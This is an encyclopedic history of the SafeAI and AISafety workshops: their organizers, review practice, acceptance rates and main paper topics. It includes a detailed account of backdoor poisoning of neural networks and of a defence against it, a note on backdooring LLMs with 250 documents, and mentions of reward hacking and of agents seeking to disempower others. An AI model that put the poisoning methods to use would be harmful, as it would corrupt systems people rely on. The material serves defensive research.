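# SafeAI and AISafety: the AI safety workshops held at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences

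## What the two workshops are and why they were attached to AAAI and IJCAI

SafeAI and AISafety are two series of academic workshops on the safety of artificial intelligence. SafeAI met at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence from 2019 to 2023. AISafety met at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in editions numbered 2019 to 2024. The two series had eleven editions in all. Largely the same people organized both, and they called AISafety a "sister" workshop on the SafeAI 2020 scope page. The one-word name "AISafety" refers to the workshop, not to the field of AI safety.

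### The host conferences

The AAAI conference is named after its sponsor, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It began in 1980 and now meets every year. IJCAI began in 1969, met every second year until 2015 and has met annually since. It usually accepts a fifth or fewer of submitted papers. In some years it meets jointly with a regional conference, as it did with the European one (ECAI) in 2022.

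AAAI and IJCAI are both general AI conferences. AAAI describes its series as reaching "across the entirety of AI and its affiliated disciplines", which in practice means planning, search, logical reasoning and systems of several interacting agents as well as machine learning. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) focus more narrowly on systems that learn from data. They are more influential in that area, and both rank ahead of AAAI in Google Scholar's citation ranking of AI venues. A workshop at AAAI or IJCAI therefore reaches a wider range of AI researchers than one at ICLR, but probably fewer of the people who train the largest neural networks.

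A co-located workshop is a small meeting at a larger conference, with its own organizers and reviewers. The organizers propose a topic to the host, issue a call for papers and choose which to accept. The host provides the dates, the rooms and an audience already there for the main event. Workshops at the same conference compete for that audience. Aha, Alderucci and colleagues listed thirty-nine in their report on AAAI's 2022 workshops. Besides SafeAI, the programme included workshops on adversarial machine learning, robust system assurance and trustworthy autonomous systems, which could also interest safety researchers.

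The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that co-organized SafeAI, explained the arrangement a few days after the first meeting. In *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), it wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give good safety research a place to publish. A free-standing meeting could also have published papers, but only a conference that AI researchers already attended could introduce the subject to people who had not gone looking for it.

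### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Safety engineering is the established discipline of showing that systems such as aircraft, trains, cars and industrial plants are acceptably safe. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and design against them. They then assemble the assurance, which is the evidence and argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Machine learning disrupts this procedure because nobody writes down the rule by which a trained network recognizes a pedestrian, so an inspector has no rule to check. In their 2019 call for papers, the AISafety organizers called the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering "inadequate" for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy.

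The other meaning comes from researchers who worry about more capable systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. Their concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Alignment can fail even when every part of the system works. For example, a cleaning robot might smash a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, which is called a negative side effect, or cover its own camera so that it registers no dirt, which is called reward hacking. These researchers also study corrigibility, which is whether a system will let people correct it or shut it down.

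Some engineers doubted that AI safety was about safety at all. In November 2018 a member of a mailing list for system-safety specialists pointed colleagues to an AI safety researcher's website. Peter Bernard Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied that the term "may or may not have anything to do with safety as we conceive it". His message, *AI and safety* (Ladkin, 2018), quoted an outline of the field that ran from tampered training data, through side effects and human control, to the alignment of superintelligent machines. He objected that nothing in the outline was connected to harm or damage, which safety measures exist to avoid, and he suspected that it was actually about reliability. Engineers distinguish the two because a train that fails to start is unreliable but safe, while a machine can meet its specification and still injure someone.

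Ladkin was writing five days after the deadline for the first SafeAI, but not about the workshop. His complaint is fair when applied to an item such as tampered data, which becomes a safety matter only once somebody works out who could get hurt. It is weaker when applied to side effects and loss of control, which are hazards in the engineer's sense as soon as the system controls anything physical.

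### From SAFECOMP to AAAI

The attempt to join these two groups began at an engineering conference, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security (SAFECOMP), which dates from 1979. On 18 September 2018, the day before its main programme opened in Västerås, Sweden, SAFECOMP hosted the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE). The chairs were Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. The timetable in SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) lists mostly talks on automated driving and machine-learning reliability, but also one on the neuropsychology of human values and another on how the "mindsets" of AI and system safety differ.

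The WAISE organizers invited engineers directly. Alexander's *Call for Papers* (2018) announced the workshop on the mailing list where Ladkin would later voice his doubts, and Faria's *WAISE 2018* (2018) repeated the announcement there ten days afterwards. The invitation also named AI, ethics, robotics and standardization as communities the organizers hoped to attract. The steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety.

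Submissions to SafeAI 2019 closed on 5 November 2018, seven weeks after WAISE. SafeAI clearly grew out of WAISE, although its organizers did not mention WAISE in their call. Espinoza is listed first on both organizing committees, and fifteen of the eighteen topics in the SafeAI call repeat WAISE topics, many almost word for word.

The three new topics were corrigibility and interruptibility, the safety of AGI, and platforms for evaluating safety. The organizers dropped model-based engineering, the use of AI within safety engineering, and weaponization. They also dropped two lines that had named value and goal alignment, which is odd for a workshop moving towards AI researchers, though they kept a question about "ethically aligned" systems. Overall, the subject changed much less than the audience. At WAISE, Espinoza and the other chairs had told safety engineers that AI would force them to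 revisit their methods. At AAAI, the message for AI researchers was that safety should be a design principle, not an option.

AAAI and IJCAI audiences had already encountered some of these topics. The 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics included "Corrigibility", a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the control of advanced AI. "Corrigibility" introduced the concept it is named after, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its acceptance. A year later, the successor workshop in Phoenix gave three sessions to "AI & Safety". The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists talks by Russell on value alignment and Paul Christiano on human oversight, with opening remarks by Max Tegmark and Richard Mallah. Mallah later became an organizer of both SafeAI and AISafety.

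IJCAI had its own workshop on ethics for AI in July 2016, with Theodorou and Yampolskiy among the speakers. Its organizers complained in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that much of the debate about AI's dangers had taken place in "a scientific vacuum", without the experience of working AI researchers. The later argument for meeting at AAAI was similar.

In 2018 AAAI also hosted an engineering workshop on dependable and secure machine-learning systems, whose organizers used the autonomous car as an example of a system that needs a high level of trust. Engineering safety and worries about advanced AI had thus both reached AAAI before SafeAI began, though mostly in separate workshops, with the worries about advanced AI under the heading of ethics. The two overlapped in AAAI's 2017 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*, whose papers include "The Off-Switch Game",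 on whether a machine would let a person switch it off, and another on formalizing risk management and safety standards. SafeAI did not formally grow out of any of these meetings, but they made the topic familiar, and some of the people involved in SafeAI came from them.

### The aims and the standing questions

In the 2019 call the organizers of SafeAI wrote that the field must "bridge short-term with long-term issues, idealistic with pragmatic solutions". They wanted the same for operations and policy, and for industry and academia. Under this aim they set eight questions:

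1. How far do existing methods for making AI and machine learning safe go, and where are the gaps?
2. How can engineers design software architectures for AI that deserve trust?
3. How can AI systems become more ethically aligned?
4. What does safe interaction between people and machines demand of safety engineering?
5. What experience does industry have to offer?
6. How can researchers characterize AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
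7. How can the field arrive at solid technical visions and new paradigms?
8. How do capability and generality, and the trade-offs with performance, affect safety?

Engineers are concerned with architectures, human-machine interaction and industrial experience. Whether a system becomes harder to make safe as it can do more kinds of things is not an engineer's concern in the same way, since the question hardly comes up for a brake controller with one job. The two groups had most to say to each other on the sixth question, because hazard analysis and tests for dangerous behaviour are both ways of finding out what a system might do wrong.

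For AISafety 2019, the organizers posed ten questions on mostly the same topics as the SafeAI call. The new topics were how features such as explainability and accountability contribute to safety, and how to evaluate AI safety. The organizers also stated the connection to AGI explicitly in the opening paragraph, whereas the SafeAI call referred less directly to systems that are "more general".

The call for SafeAI 2023 repeats the eight SafeAI questions almost word for word, though the text around them changed a little over the years. In 2019 the goal was systems that are "truly safe". In the 2021 call, preserved as *SafeAI 2021* on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, it was systems that are "demonstrably safe". The new wording is closer to the engineers' idea of assurance, since another person can check a demonstration. The change may not mean much, though, because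 *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, a summary of the same edition by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), still uses "truly".

The remit was so wide that every paper was easy for someone to criticise. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned participants that "it's probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", because each author had probably missed something important from another point of view. They invited criticism anyway and asked people to keep it constructive.

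### Organizers and editions

The five organizers of SafeAI 2019 came from most of the fields the workshop was meant to connect. Espinoza came from CEA LIST, an institute of France's atomic energy commission, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen from the research laboratories of Lockheed Martin, the aerospace company. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool works on verifying neural networks, which means proving that a network stays within stated bounds. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València studies how to measure what AI systems can do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge connected the workshop to CSER, which studies threats to human survival.

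Mallah, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, and Xin Cynthia Chen, then at the University of Hong Kong, joined the organizers for AISafety 2019. Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Freddy Lécué of the electronics company Thales helped organize that edition only. John McDermid of York joined in 2020. He was a safety engineer who had served on SAFECOMP's programme committee, and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists him as lead author of the 2019 invited talk, on the safety assurance of autonomous systems. The reviewers were similarly mixed, and in 2021 they included Russell, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and people from Renault, Intel and the safety consultancy Adelard.

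The order of editors on the proceedings shows how the leadership changed. Espinoza is first editor of every volume through AISafety 2021, where Gabriel Pedroza, also of CEA LIST, first appears, listed last. Half a year later, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2022) lists Pedroza first and gives Espinoza's affiliation as ECSEL JU, a European public-private partnership for electronics. Pedroza is first editor of every later volume in both series. Espinoza remained an editor of AISafety but not of SafeAI 2023. Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Theodorou, the former WAISE chair, organized that edition, with Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah and McDermid as the steering committee.

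Ó hÉigeartaigh last appears as an editor of SafeAI 2022. After that, Mallah was the only editor from an institution founded to deal with extreme risks, so the workshops' connection to work on advanced AI depended on fewer people than it had at the start.

The pandemic moved four editions online. The organizers of AISafety 2020 had planned to meet in Yokohama on 11 and 12 July 2020, but the host conference was postponed to January 2021. They still published the proceedings in July, about six months before anyone presented the papers. In 2023 AISafety merged for one year with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to keep a system within limits while it learns by trial and error. The table combines *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, the workshop's record in the computer-science bibliography dblp, with the volumes published in CEUR-WS, a free online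 series of workshop proceedings.

| Edition | Date | Place | Host conference | CEUR-WS volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 27 January 2019 | Honolulu | AAAI-19 | 2301 |
| AISafety 2019 | 11–12 August 2019 | Macao | IJCAI-19 | 2419 |
| SafeAI 2020 | 7 February 2020 | New York | AAAI-20 | 2560 |
| AISafety 2020 | January 2021 (planned for July 2020) | Online (planned for Yokohama) | IJCAI-PRICAI 2020 | 2640 |
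| SafeAI 2021 | 8 February 2021 | Online | AAAI-21 | 2808 |
| AISafety 2021 | August 2021 | Online | IJCAI-21 | 2916 |
| SafeAI 2022 | 28 February–1 March 2022 | Online | AAAI-22 | 3087 |
| AISafety 2022 | 24–25 July 2022 | Vienna | IJCAI-ECAI 2022 | 3215 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 13–14 February 2023 | Washington, DC | AAAI-23 | 3381 |
| AISafety-SafeRL 2023 (joint edition) | 21–22 August 2023 | Macao | IJCAI-23 | 3505 |
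| AISafety 2024 | 4 August 2024 | Jeju, South Korea | IJCAI-24 | 3856 |

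## How a paper was reviewed, debated and published

### What authors could send

SafeAI and AISafety took full technical papers, position papers and proposals for talks. A position paper argues for a view or a research direction and doesn't need a finished result. A talk proposal was an abstract of at most one page with a short biography of the speaker, who didn't have to write a paper afterward. This probably suited people in industry, who may have useful experience of a safety problem but no time or permission to write it up.

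The requested length of position papers increased over the years. AISafety asked for two to four pages in 2019, compared with six or seven for a full paper. By 2022 SafeAI asked for four to six pages, and six to eight for a full paper. In 2024 AISafety asked for five to seven pages for a position paper and seven to nine for a full paper, but these included references and appendices. In the early calls, the organizers also invited position papers for the AI Safety Landscape, a project they began at AISafety 2019 to agree on a map of the field's terms and subfields. They had dropped that category by 2022.

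In 2020 AISafety also invited papers that IJCAI had rejected, and authors could attach the IJCAI reviews. SafeAI made the same offer for papers that AAAI had rejected, and AISafety repeated its offer in 2022 and 2024. Authors got a quick second chance with people who cared about the topic, and the committee got some extra reviews, but some submissions had already been rejected by a more selective venue.

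### Review

Both workshops used single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves. Authors could choose to hide their names too. The organizers promised two or three reviewers per paper and reported at least two in their prefaces.

Reviewing was fast. SafeAI 2020 closed submissions on 20 November 2019 and announced decisions 18 days later, on 8 December. AISafety allowed 14 days in 2022 and 25 in 2024. The timetables included no stage for authors to respond to reviews. Reviewers had few papers to read, though. At two reviews per paper, the 44 submissions to SafeAI 2021 needed 88 reviews. Espinoza and colleagues list 55 committee members and three additional reviewers, so each needed to read about 1.5 papers on average.

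Single-blind review carries some risk of favouritism in a small field, and the organizers submitted work to their own workshops. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored a poster at SafeAI 2021. Pedroza, the lead organizer of SafeAI 2023, co-authored a short paper there with two committee members. This is common at workshops, but neither preface describes how the chairs handled such conflicts of interest.

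### Who judged the papers

The SafeAI 2021 committee, including the eight organizers, breaks down as follows by main employer.

| Employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 26 | Berkeley, York, Bristol, Waterloo |
| Public and non-profit research institutes | 10 | CEA LIST, LAAS-CNRS, Fraunhofer |
| Technology, software and chip companies, and one bank | 9 | IBM, NVIDIA, Intel, Google DeepMind |
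| Car industry | 3 | Renault, the parts supplier DENSO, a self-driving company |
| Safety and engineering consultancies | 3 | Adelard, Frazer-Nash |
| Aerospace | 2 | Lockheed Martin, an Airbus subsidiary |
| Non-profit AI organizations | 2 | Partnership on AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Standards bodies | 0 | |

Renault was the only carmaker. Six of the 55 committee members worked mainly on alignment or on extreme risks from AI: Russell and Mark Nitzberg from Berkeley, Yampolskiy, Krakovna, Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A broader count would include people such as Sandhya Saisubramanian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who gave an invited talk that year on negative side effects. If the chairs had assigned two reviewers to each paper at random, about one paper in five would have gone to at least one of the six. An alignment paper had better odds than that, because chairs normally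 match papers to reviewers' expertise.

The committee later moved further towards engineering. Leaving out the organizers, four of the 47 members in 2021 were alignment researchers by the same narrow count. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists 53 members, and of those four only Russell and Yampolskiy remain. By then the committee had reviewers from BMW and Audi as well as Renault, and one from LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, the closest to a standards body on any of these lists. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names 41 reviewers, including none of the four. AISafety was the sister workshop, so the comparison isn't exact, but 20 of the 41 had also reviewed for SafeAI 2021.

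### Decisions and acceptance rates

The committee could accept a submission as a full paper, accept it as a poster, or reject it. Talk proposals were a separate and much smaller category. At SafeAI 2021 each poster came with a two-minute pitch, and most also appeared in the proceedings as short papers. At SafeAI 2023 each of the eleven "posters" had a five-minute talk, half the length of a full paper's.

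The table gives figures for five editions. The 2019 figures come from Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, and the 2020 figures come from Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*. The rest come from the prefaces.

| Edition | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full papers ÷ submissions | All accepted ÷ submissions |
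|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 33 | 12 | – | 10 | 12/33 = 36.4% | 22/33 = 66.7% |
| SafeAI 2020 | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 13/45 = 28.9% | 30/45 = 66.7% |
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 13/44 = 29.5% | 25/44 = 56.8% |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 11 | 17/48 = 35.4% | 28/48 = 58.3% |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8/11 = 72.7% | 8/11 = 72.7% |

Barash and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 39% for 2019, which would be 13 of 33 papers. Either they made a mistake or one accepted paper was withdrawn. Across the four SafeAI editions, the committee accepted 55 of 170 submissions as full papers (32%) and 105 in some form (62%).

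The full-paper acceptance rate makes SafeAI look more selective than it was. The organizers divided the number of accepted full papers by all submissions, including position papers and talk proposals, so a submitted full paper's chance of acceptance may have been higher. About six in ten submissions got onto the programme in some form, at least three times the usual rate for IJCAI's main conference.

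The number of full papers accepted also seems to depend on the length of the workshop. The committee accepted 12 or 13 for each one-day edition in 2019, 2020 and 2021, although submissions ranged from 33 to 45. It accepted 17 for the two-day edition in 2023. If the number of slots is fixed, the acceptance rate falls when submissions rise, even if the committee's standards stay the same.

Differences of a few percentage points in acceptance rate between years mean very little. Accepting one more full paper would have raised the rate by 2.3 points at SafeAI 2021 and by nine at AISafety 2024. If a committee accepts each paper with some fixed probability, then 8 acceptances out of 11 are consistent, at the 95% level, with a probability between about 43% and 90%. That range is still above SafeAI's 32% for full papers, so AISafety 2024 was probably easier to get into as a full paper. It may not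 have been easier to get into overall, since some of its eight papers might have been posters in a year that had posters. The fall in submissions is easier to interpret than the acceptance rate, with 41 reviewers for only 11 papers in 2024.

### The debate

In the call for the 2019 edition of AISafety, the organizers wrote that they wanted "much-needed debate" to keep people engaged, and planned short pitches followed by a common panel. According to the later prefaces, a session chair introduced the speakers and kept time, and each author of a full paper spoke for ten minutes. A discussant assigned to read all the session's papers then gave a critical review of them, and the authors, the discussant and the audience debated the papers.

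At the workshops, a discussant had to comment on several papers at once, often from different fields, whereas at most academic meetings an author just answers a question or two. One session at SafeAI 2021 included a paper on lessons from criminal and civil law for designers of learning agents and another on agents that can modify themselves. The discussion was also the authors' first chance to answer criticism, because they had not been able to reply to their reviewers.

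The organizers knew this could go badly. In *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) told participants to "temper your criticism with constructive discussions" and added that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". Pedroza and colleagues asked for constructive criticism again in their 2022 slides, but left out the remark about being interdisciplinary.

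The committee chose five candidates for the SafeAI 2020 best paper award, and everyone at the workshop could vote. SafeAI announced two winners. SafeAI 2021 kept the debate format, although it met entirely online. The AISafety 2024 organizers ruled out remote presentations because they could not guarantee streaming and did not want the extra work of a hybrid event. In exceptional cases, they would consider letting someone else at the conference present the paper.

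The debate usually came too late to improve the published paper. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019) put *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* online a week before the meeting in Honolulu, and the SafeAI 2022 volume appeared 13 days before the workshop. Authors could use what they learned from the discussant only in a later paper. The organizers of SafeAI 2020 and of AISafety in 2020 and 2022 planned special journal issues after the workshops, where some authors could have done this.

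### Publication in CEUR-WS

Accepted papers went into the CEUR-WS proceedings unless their authors opted out. Authors kept the copyright, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work with credit. In their 2020 instructions, SafeAI's organizers called CEUR-WS "archival" only in the sense that nobody can remove a paper once it is published, and compared it to arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. The calls for SafeAI 2022 and AISafety 2024 used the same wording.

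The comparison between CEUR-WS and arXiv is a little misleading. Most authors take archival publication to mean citable proceedings, which usually prevent the same paper from appearing as new work elsewhere. Main AI conferences normally accept a paper that is already on arXiv, but they often refuse one that has appeared in proceedings. CEUR-WS also has conditions that arXiv does not. When AISafety merged with the Safe RL workshop in 2023, Safe RL authors could choose to publish in CEUR-WS. In *AI Safety - Safe RL Joint Workshop*, the organizers warned them that the manuscript had to be original and that CEUR-WS did not accept double submissions.

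In return, authors got a permanent, free and peer-reviewed publication that other people could find and cite. The bibliography dblp lists each paper from the 2021 edition under *SafeAI@AAAI 2021*. Scopus, a commercial citation database, also indexes CEUR-WS volumes and even has a record for the organizers' summary, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2022)* (2022). Indexing matters most to researchers whose university or funder counts indexed publications, and to doctoral students who need their first one.

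Publishing in the SafeAI proceedings could make it harder for authors to submit the same work to a larger venue, or even to another workshop. AAAI's 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning, for example, accepted papers under review elsewhere but not papers already published in a peer-reviewed venue. A paper from the SafeAI proceedings would have been ineligible unless its author added enough new material to make it a different paper.

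### Safety workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR

Workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR usually avoid this problem by being non-archival. The organizers post accepted papers on the workshop's website or on OpenReview, a public reviewing platform, and issue no formal proceedings, so authors can normally submit the same paper to a main conference. But such papers seldom get their own entries in Scopus or dblp, so they count for less where indexing matters. Individual workshops sometimes arrange their own proceedings.

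NeurIPS and ICLR workshops also usually ask for anonymous submissions, but the practice depends more on the research community than on the host conference. The adversarial workshop at AAAI in 2022 required anonymity and used OpenReview. Safe RL, one half of the joint event at IJCAI in 2023, also required anonymity. In its *Call for papers*, the organizers told authors to report overlap with other work by email so that the paper would not identify them. AISafety remained single-blind the following year.

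SafeAI authors submitted in November for a meeting in late January or February, and AISafety authors submitted in May for a meeting in July or August. NeurIPS holds its workshops in December, and ICLR usually in April or May. A researcher could show early work at a NeurIPS workshop and send it to SafeAI the next year, but going from SafeAI to a NeurIPS workshop was harder because of SafeAI's proceedings.

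The Safe Generative AI Workshop and AISafety differ more in their audiences than in their rules. The Safe Generative AI Workshop, held at NeurIPS on 15 December 2024, dealt only with generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its organizers started from the worry that AI systems smarter than people could endanger society, and also listed harmful content, adversarial attacks and privacy. They recruited reviewers through an open sign-up form. At AISafety that year, safeguarding generative AI was one of eleven questions, and one of the two keynotes was about certifying AI for aviation.

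IJCAI still allows workshops of the older kind. It encourages meetings between groups "unaware of each other's research" in its call for 2026 workshop proposals. People can attend a workshop without registering for the main conference, which makes it cheaper for a safety engineer to come for a day or two. IJCAI sets no rule on whether workshop papers are archival, so each workshop's organizers can decide. The SafeAI and AISafety opt-out was a reasonable compromise for authors. They could present a paper, hear the discussant's criticism and keep the work eligible for a main conference, but they gave up the citable publication.

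## What the workshops published

SafeAI and AISafety published more papers on robustness than on any other subject. A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input is noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. The table sorts the 38 full papers from SafeAI 2021, SafeAI 2023 and AISafety 2024 by subject. The lists of papers come from Espinoza and colleagues for 2021 and from Pedroza and colleagues for 2023 and 2024.

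Each paper counts once, under the main question its title indicates, or under the theme of its session if the title is unclear. Proofs that a model withstands altered inputs count as work on robustness. Methods for training an agent to stay within safety limits count as work on the agent's goals.

| Group | SafeAI 2021 | SafeAI 2023 | AISafety 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and detection of unusual inputs | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
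| Assurance and testing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Agents' goals and side effects | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Ethics, law and incidents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All full papers | 13 | 17 | 8 | 38 |

The robustness group includes several papers on attacks against image classifiers and a method for spotting deepfake videos by estimating the heart rate of the person on screen.

At SafeAI, the share of papers on agents' goals fell from 23% in 2021 to 18% in 2023, but the number stayed at three. Classifying a few borderline papers differently could turn this into a large fall or a small rise. For example, the 2021 paper on criminal and civil law counts here as a law paper, but it is also about what learning agents should avoid doing.

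The change at AISafety is much clearer. By the same rule, seven of the 13 full papers that dblp lists for AISafety 2019 were about agents' goals, compared with none of the eight in 2024. If those seven had been distributed at random among the 21 papers from both years, the chance of none falling in 2024 would have been about 1.5%. The organizers had announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning for 2024, but none of the eight titles mentions it.

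The invited speakers covered a wider range of topics than the papers. According to CSER, SafeAI 2019 had talks by Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain on adversarial robustness and by Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, on assured autonomy. In 2023 Stuart Russell joined a panel on AGI and alignment, and Martin Rothfelder of Siemens presented a research project on driverless regional trains.

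### Finding poisoned training data

The best paper at SafeAI 2019 was about robustness. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues at IBM Research (2018), proposed a way to find backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model, often through its training data. For example, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and labels them as speed limits. The network learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it reads any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit. Normal testing misses the problem because the test pictures have no stickers.

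Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add mislabelled examples but could not touch the training procedure or the finished network. Their method, activation clustering, has four steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network again and record the activations of its last hidden layer, which are the numbers that this layer passes on to the output.
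3. Separate the examples by class and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.

The method works because the network uses different features to reach the same answer. It identifies a real speed-limit sign from the features of speed-limit signs and a poisoned example from those of a stop sign plus a sticker, so the two kinds of example tend to land in different groups.

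But k-means always produces two groups, even when a class is clean, so Chen and colleagues offered three ways to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable was to remove a group, train a new network on the remaining data and have it classify the removed examples. They divided the number that got their original label by the number that got the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison, and the other label shows which class the poisoned examples came from. For a class of handwritten zeros, the score was 15.18 for a clean group and 0.01 for a poisoned one.

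The second test takes less computation because it only compares the sizes of the groups. When 15% of a class was poison, the split was usually 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly, but sometimes as unevenly as 70 to 30, so the test works only if the defender can assume poison makes up a small part of the class. The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the score for one class of warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison.

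Chen and colleagues reported that, with 10% of the handwritten digits poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It reached 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether k-means would split the class by digit and miss the poison, accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

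They could also repair a network by giving the poisoned examples their true labels and continuing to train. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The repair cut error rates from about a third to below 2%.

Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", but later researchers found several weaknesses. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering a network's internal features separates the data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not tell clean sets of images from sets containing backdoor examples. This was a harder test than the original, since the weaknesses were already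 present in normally trained models rather than planted by an attacker. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested activation clustering and four other defences, and all five showed failures when several attacks took place at once.

The original setting was small compared with large language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) showed that only 250 documents were enough to plant backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Activation clustering looks for a sizeable second group within each labelled class. The text used to train a language model has no such classes, and 250 documents would probably be too few to form a visible group anyway.

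The paper doesn't seem to have appeared later in a journal or at a main conference, but IBM released the method in its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so other researchers could easily test it. Backdoors remained a topic at the workshop. At SafeAI 2023, two full papers and one short paper dealt with backdoors or poisoned data.

### Objectives that go wrong

The two papers in this part are from alignment research, and neither has experiments. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists the first, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), as an invited talk. Eckersley argued that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function that ranks every possible outcome. His examples included autonomous weapons and systems that allocate doctors' time.

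Eckersley started from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that some very plausible principles contradict each other. The simplest case he used, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has a cycle of four steps:

1. Begin with a population of very happy people. Make them all slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This is no worse, because everybody already there gains and the new lives are good ones.
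2. Level everyone out at a low but positive welfare. If the added group was large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raise everyone's welfare by a small amount, so that it is still low. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original population. Some population of very happy people must be at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, and the cycle can begin with that one.

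The last population is therefore both better than the first and no better than it, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argued that learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because people's own choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same conflict.

He proposed making the machine uncertain instead, and proved how much uncertainty it would need. One option is to let it treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it.

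The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking must break at least one of the principles in the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of *n* steps, at least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being the wrong one to follow, which is 25% for the four-step cycle.

These proofs are short and convincing, but they don't fully support the advice. A machine could consider several possible objectives, weight each by its probability and maximize the average. It would be uncertain about its objective but would still rank every outcome, so the original contradiction would return. Eckersley's suggestions for how to act are more useful. For instance, the machine could act only when the best option beats the second best by some margin, and otherwise ask a person.

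He also conjectured that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't do this unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture seems doubtful, since resources and control are useful for most objectives, and an agent that doesn't know which objective is right may want them even more. No journal or main-conference version of the paper seems to have followed.

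Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined a general remedy for such side effects at SafeAI 2021. An impact regularizer is a penalty for changing the world more than necessary. In simplified notation, the agent's reward becomes

R = R_spec − λ × d(s, b)

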